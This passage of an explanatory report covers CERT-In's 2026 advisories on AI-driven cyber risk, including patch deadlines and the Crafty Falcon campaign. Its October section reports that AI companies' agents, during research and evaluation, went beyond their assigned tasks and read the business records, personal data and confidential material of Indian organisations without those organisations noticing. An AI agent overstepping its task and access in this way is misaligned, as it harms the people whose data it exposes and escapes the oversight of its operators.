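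In August CERT-In asked the teenage researcher to stop publicising vulnerabilities while they were being fixed. He refused and accused the agency of incompetence, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In asks teen researcher to hold off public vulnerability disclosures* (2026). CERT-In had good reason to ask, because publishing an unfixed flaw shows attackers where to look. But if a flaw is still unfixed three months after a researcher reports it privately, publicity may be the only way left to press for a repair.

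Some of the delay may not be CERT-In's fault. The organisation that runs a website normally has to repair it, while CERT-In passes on the report and presses for action. But CERT-In also has legal power to give directions, and how often it used that power in these cases is unknown.

In October a researcher said that the Election Commission and CERT-In had received warnings in July about flaws in ECINET, the commission's app, according to Hindustan Times' *ECINET flaws were flagged to poll body, cyber-security agency CERT-In in July* (2026).

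Bahl was talking about incidents when he described responding in real time, and both of these cases were software flaws, so they don't contradict him. They are more relevant to the war room and Mythos, because if AI finds many more vulnerabilities and the same organisations have to repair them, the backlog of repairs could grow even as CERT-In gets better at finding flaws.

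## 2026: CERT-In's warnings move from phishing to AI agents

In October 2025 Bahl warned about people using AI to deceive other people. A year later CERT-In was reporting incidents in which the attacker was an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions on computers with little human direction. The warnings and guidance that CERT-In published from April 2026 show this change. Bahl's own remarks from 2026 are few, and none found so far discusses the agent incidents.

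### The April advisory

On 26 April 2026 CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks", as Lokmat Times' *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid 'Mythos' concerns* reported. CERT-In warned that frontier AI models, the most capable available at a given time, could find software flaws, build attacks that exploit them and run several stages of an attack.

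It is less clear how much human help they would need. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* mentions "minimal human intervention" in one paragraph and no human assistance in another. If a criminal still has to choose targets and correct mistakes, his working hours limit how many attacks he can run. "Minimal human intervention" is the safer description, since a month later CERT-In was still describing fully automated attacks as a possibility.

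CERT-In still warned about phishing, saying that AI could write convincing messages in several languages, and advised people to verify suspicious ones. It gave its most demanding advice to organisations, telling them to fix critical flaws within 24 hours because attackers using AI could exploit them within hours of discovery. For small firms, it suggested cheaper measures, such as automatic updates and outside security services.

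The advisory came soon after the finance and IT ministers met the heads of CERT-In, the central bank and the State Bank of India, according to The Week's *From Nirmala Sitharaman to Ashwini Vaishnaw, why India is running scared* (2026). The concern then was what new models such as Mythos could do. Zee Business's account of the advisory mentions no Indian case of an attacker using one.

According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), CERT-In's advisory lacks the statutory force of the 2022 Directions, but regulators increasingly treat high-severity advisories as a standard for compliance. A company that takes three days to fix a critical flaw may therefore have to explain the delay after a breach.

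### The May blueprint

CERT-In set out its full advice on 25 May in the 38-page *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). Its main argument is that AI helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, so an organisation that checks its systems once a year leaves them exposed for too long. CERT-In recommends continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely, and testing whether backups can be restored.

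Phishing is one of several threats in the blueprint, alongside automated searches for flaws, AI-generated malware and attacks on organisations' own AI systems. CERT-In repeated Bahl's argument more cautiously, writing that AI-written messages "may bypass traditional awareness-based detection mechanisms" because they are realistic and personal. The technical measures it proposed, including sender authentication and set procedures for verifying requests that appear to come from executives, don't depend on a reader noticing anything odd.

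The blueprint also gives target times for dealing with flaws:

| Type of flaw | Fix or contain within |
|---|---|
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects internet-facing or vital systems | 12 hours, where feasible |
| Critical, and exposed to the outside | 1 day |
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented protections are in place |
| Critical, and affects high-value internal systems | 3 days |
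| High severity | 5 days |

If the supplier has not released a fix, CERT-In recommends isolating the system, restricting access or switching off the vulnerable feature. It also proposes a 60-day plan. In the first week, an organisation would fix its most dangerous flaws and turn on security logging. By day 30, it would have listed its AI systems and rehearsed its response to a ransomware attack. In the second month, it would test its defences with simulated attacks.

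These targets are very ambitious. If Nisarga Adhikary's account of unrepaired flaws on the school board's website is right, at least one public body was months behind the pace CERT-In was now recommending. In *CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2026), Khaitan & Co advised clients that the blueprint isn't binding but indicates what regulators may come to expect. The firm added that organisations would have to significantly improve how they repair flaws if the deadlines became law.

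### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

CERT-In's blueprint gives no figures for how much faster attackers have become. A study by the Data Security Council of India and the consultancy BCG may contain some, but the best-known figures are available only second-hand. *Building India's Cyber Shield* (Goswami, 2026) reports that the average time attackers take to exploit a newly found flaw fell from 745 days to 44 in four years, largely because of AI.

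The figures of 745 and 44 days need checking against the original study, which has not been found. Goswami assigns the study's incident totals, 1.4 million and 2.9 million, to the financial years 2022 and 2026. A press report on the study, *Indian BFSI Sector Cyberattacks 1.6 Times Global Average* (2026), assigns them to 2021 and 2025, which matches CERT-In's own counts for those calendar years. An error in the dates would not mean that the figures of 745 and 44 days are also wrong.

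If one flaw in a group of 100 goes unexploited for ten years, it adds about 36 days to the group's average. A few such flaws could therefore account for much of a high average, so a fall in the average doesn't necessarily mean that typical attacks sped up as much. The two averages also don't show how much of the fall AI caused.

The press report gives a mean of 263 days to contain a breach. A delay of almost nine months would be a serious problem for an organisation even if attackers had not become any faster.

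### Bahl's remarks in July

Bahl spoke about AI again on 13 July 2026, when the IT ministry released the second edition of a report on cyber threats to finance. CERT-In, its finance team and the security company SISA produced the report with the ministry, according to Digital India's *Press Releases*. "AI is going to play a very crucial role in various threats," he told the news agency ANI, as quoted in *Cyber Risks Shift to Trust-Based Attacks in Finance* (2026). He said organisations should start with basic, routine protections and then learn how attackers' methods were changing.

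He also said that the previous edition had correctly forecast six of seven trends. The exception was quantum computing, which he expected to become a threat within one or two years. This record is hard to assess because the news reports don't list the seven forecasts, and the forecasters judged their own accuracy. Some of the trends may have been easy to predict. The Statesman's *Six of seven last year's cyber threat predictions materialised* lists social engineering and attacks through suppliers among the threats that had gone from emerging to standard, and Bahl had already described both in January 2022.

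The new edition warned of an "AI asymmetry", in which attackers with few resources can carry out sophisticated attacks faster than defenders and regulators adapt. At the launch, Bahl called for shared responsibility and for continuous risk assessment instead of periodic checks, much as the blueprint had. The report gave financial institutions an 18-month plan, compared with 60 days in the blueprint. The longer plan includes changes to how systems are built, which a bank would struggle to finish in two months.

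According to Goswami, Bahl also said during this period that the National Security Council Secretariat was the overarching body for cybersecurity and that CERT-In was the top organisation for reporting and investigations across sectors. Regulators such as the central bank would report into that structure instead of running parallel systems. Goswami gives no date or event for the remark, and the original report has not been found. The Secretariat is under the Prime Minister's Office, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). "Investigations" probably means technical work on incidents, since CERT-In has no police powers.

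### The October advisory

On 15 October CERT-In published a critical advisory, listed among its *Advisories*, on two very different kinds of incident involving AI that had already happened. Its earlier warnings had described what AI might do.

Some incidents arose from AI companies' research and evaluation on the internet, not from criminals. Several companies told CERT-In that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during this work. The agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. In its account of these disclosures, CERT-In did not name the companies or organisations or give the number of cases.

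In the other incidents, criminals seeking money used open-source agent tools against Indian organisations. CERT-In found these tools running in many places across several countries.

The agents in the disclosed incidents belonged to the companies that had developed the models, which doesn't fit Bahl's 2025 statement that malicious actors are the first to use new technology. The incidents don't fit his account of phishing either, because the agents used login details that organisations had left exposed. Employees who read their email more carefully would not have stopped them. Phishing can still supply stolen passwords in other attacks.

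CERT-In found that the underlying weaknesses in all the recent agent incidents were conventional, which supports Bahl's July advice to start with basic hygiene. The main fear in April had instead been that frontier models would discover unknown flaws. An organisation can find and remove an exposed password without its own frontier model. The danger is that agents can search for ordinary mistakes continuously and in many places at once, so a mistake that went unnoticed for a year may now be found.

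According to CERT-In, agent tools also cut the time between first access and final harm in the criminal campaign from days to a few hours. The BCG study measures a different interval, from when someone finds a flaw to when an attacker uses it. CERT-In's comparison comes from one campaign, so it is not an average for India, and the agency did not explain which earlier attacks it used as a baseline.

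According to CERT-In's text, none of the affected organisations in the cases that AI companies disclosed detected the access themselves. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) made the weaker claim that "most" of the companies were unaware of it.

One likely reason is that a valid password makes an intruder look like a member of staff. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis told Business Standard that logging in this way sets off no alarms. Anomaly detection may also miss an agent that makes only a few ordinary-looking requests. Ganesh Iyer of Trellix, another security company, said businesses should ask for evidence that an AI defence system can identify misuse of a valid password. Both companies sell security products, though Iyer's test would apply to Trellix's too.

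Bahl said in December 2025 that continuous monitoring and advanced analytics let CERT-In "detect anomalies early". The October findings suggest that it does not always do so. CERT-In learned of the evaluation incidents from the AI companies, so its own monitoring had apparently missed them too. It did uncover the criminal campaign itself, through forensic analysis and threat hunting, in which analysts look for signs of an intruder without waiting for an alarm. CERT-In did not say whether AI helped with that work.

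### What this means for the six-hour rule

The six-hour reporting period starts only when an organisation learns of an incident, so an organisation can comply fully with the rule while an undetected AI agent reads its customer records.

Faster attacks weaken the six-hour reporting rule even when detection works. Suppose an agent enters a payment company's systems at 1 a.m. and the money is gone by 5 a.m. If staff notice the theft at 9 a.m., they have until 3 p.m., ten hours after the loss, to tell CERT-In. Even if they had noticed the entry immediately, they could have met the deadline by reporting it at 7 a.m., two hours after the money was gone.

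Better detection, and audits that look for exposed passwords before an intruder finds them, would do more than shortening the deadline. A shorter deadline would not help with attacks that nobody detects, and it would put more pressure on small firms that already struggle with six hours. A week after the advisory, the government was planning a cyber audit in response to a cluster of breaches, according to Business Standard's *Govt plans cyber audit as digital fault lines emerge amid security breaches* (2026).

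Reporting still helps protect the next victim, and the AI companies' disclosures show that useful reports can come from someone other than the victim. Once CERT-In passes on such a disclosure, the affected organisation knows about the incident and its six-hour reporting deadline starts running. But CERT-In calls these disclosures voluntary. If a company reviews its logs less carefully, or decides not to disclose what it finds, nobody else might learn of an intrusion by its agent.

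### The November warnings

On 4 November CERT-In warned of a group it calls Crafty Falcon. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) described a rise in attacks linked to unauthorised money transfers. Poireault's *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector* (2026) listed digital lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets.

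The evidence that these attackers used AI is stronger than it usually is for phishing, where either a person or a machine could have written a polished email. CERT-In and its finance team saw several AI attack tools used against the affected companies. They also found large numbers of nearly identical scripts, revised in rapid succession, which is consistent with AI-generated code but doesn't prove it. Poireault adds that most earlier campaigns with these tools had links to China, but the tools are public, so this is weak evidence of who Crafty Falcon is.

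Companies told CERT-In about the attacks, and in early October it sent some of them a restricted advisory. The companies made repairs, but the attackers returned, and CERT-In blamed "incomplete remediation". The October advisory had described the same pattern, with larger repeat attacks within days, so the two documents may be partly about the same campaign. The attackers also favoured weekends and holidays, when fewer people are watching and the six-hour period is likely to start later.

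CERT-In issued another critical advisory on 20 November, also listed in its *Advisories*. Threat hunting had now found agent tools in attacks on businesses, technology providers, government organisations, universities and research institutions. The agency also warned of payment fraud outside the financial sector, in which attackers altered business records so that normal approval procedures would send money to the wrong place. Its description of these frauds does not mention AI, and it advised checking the records behind a payment as well as the payment request.
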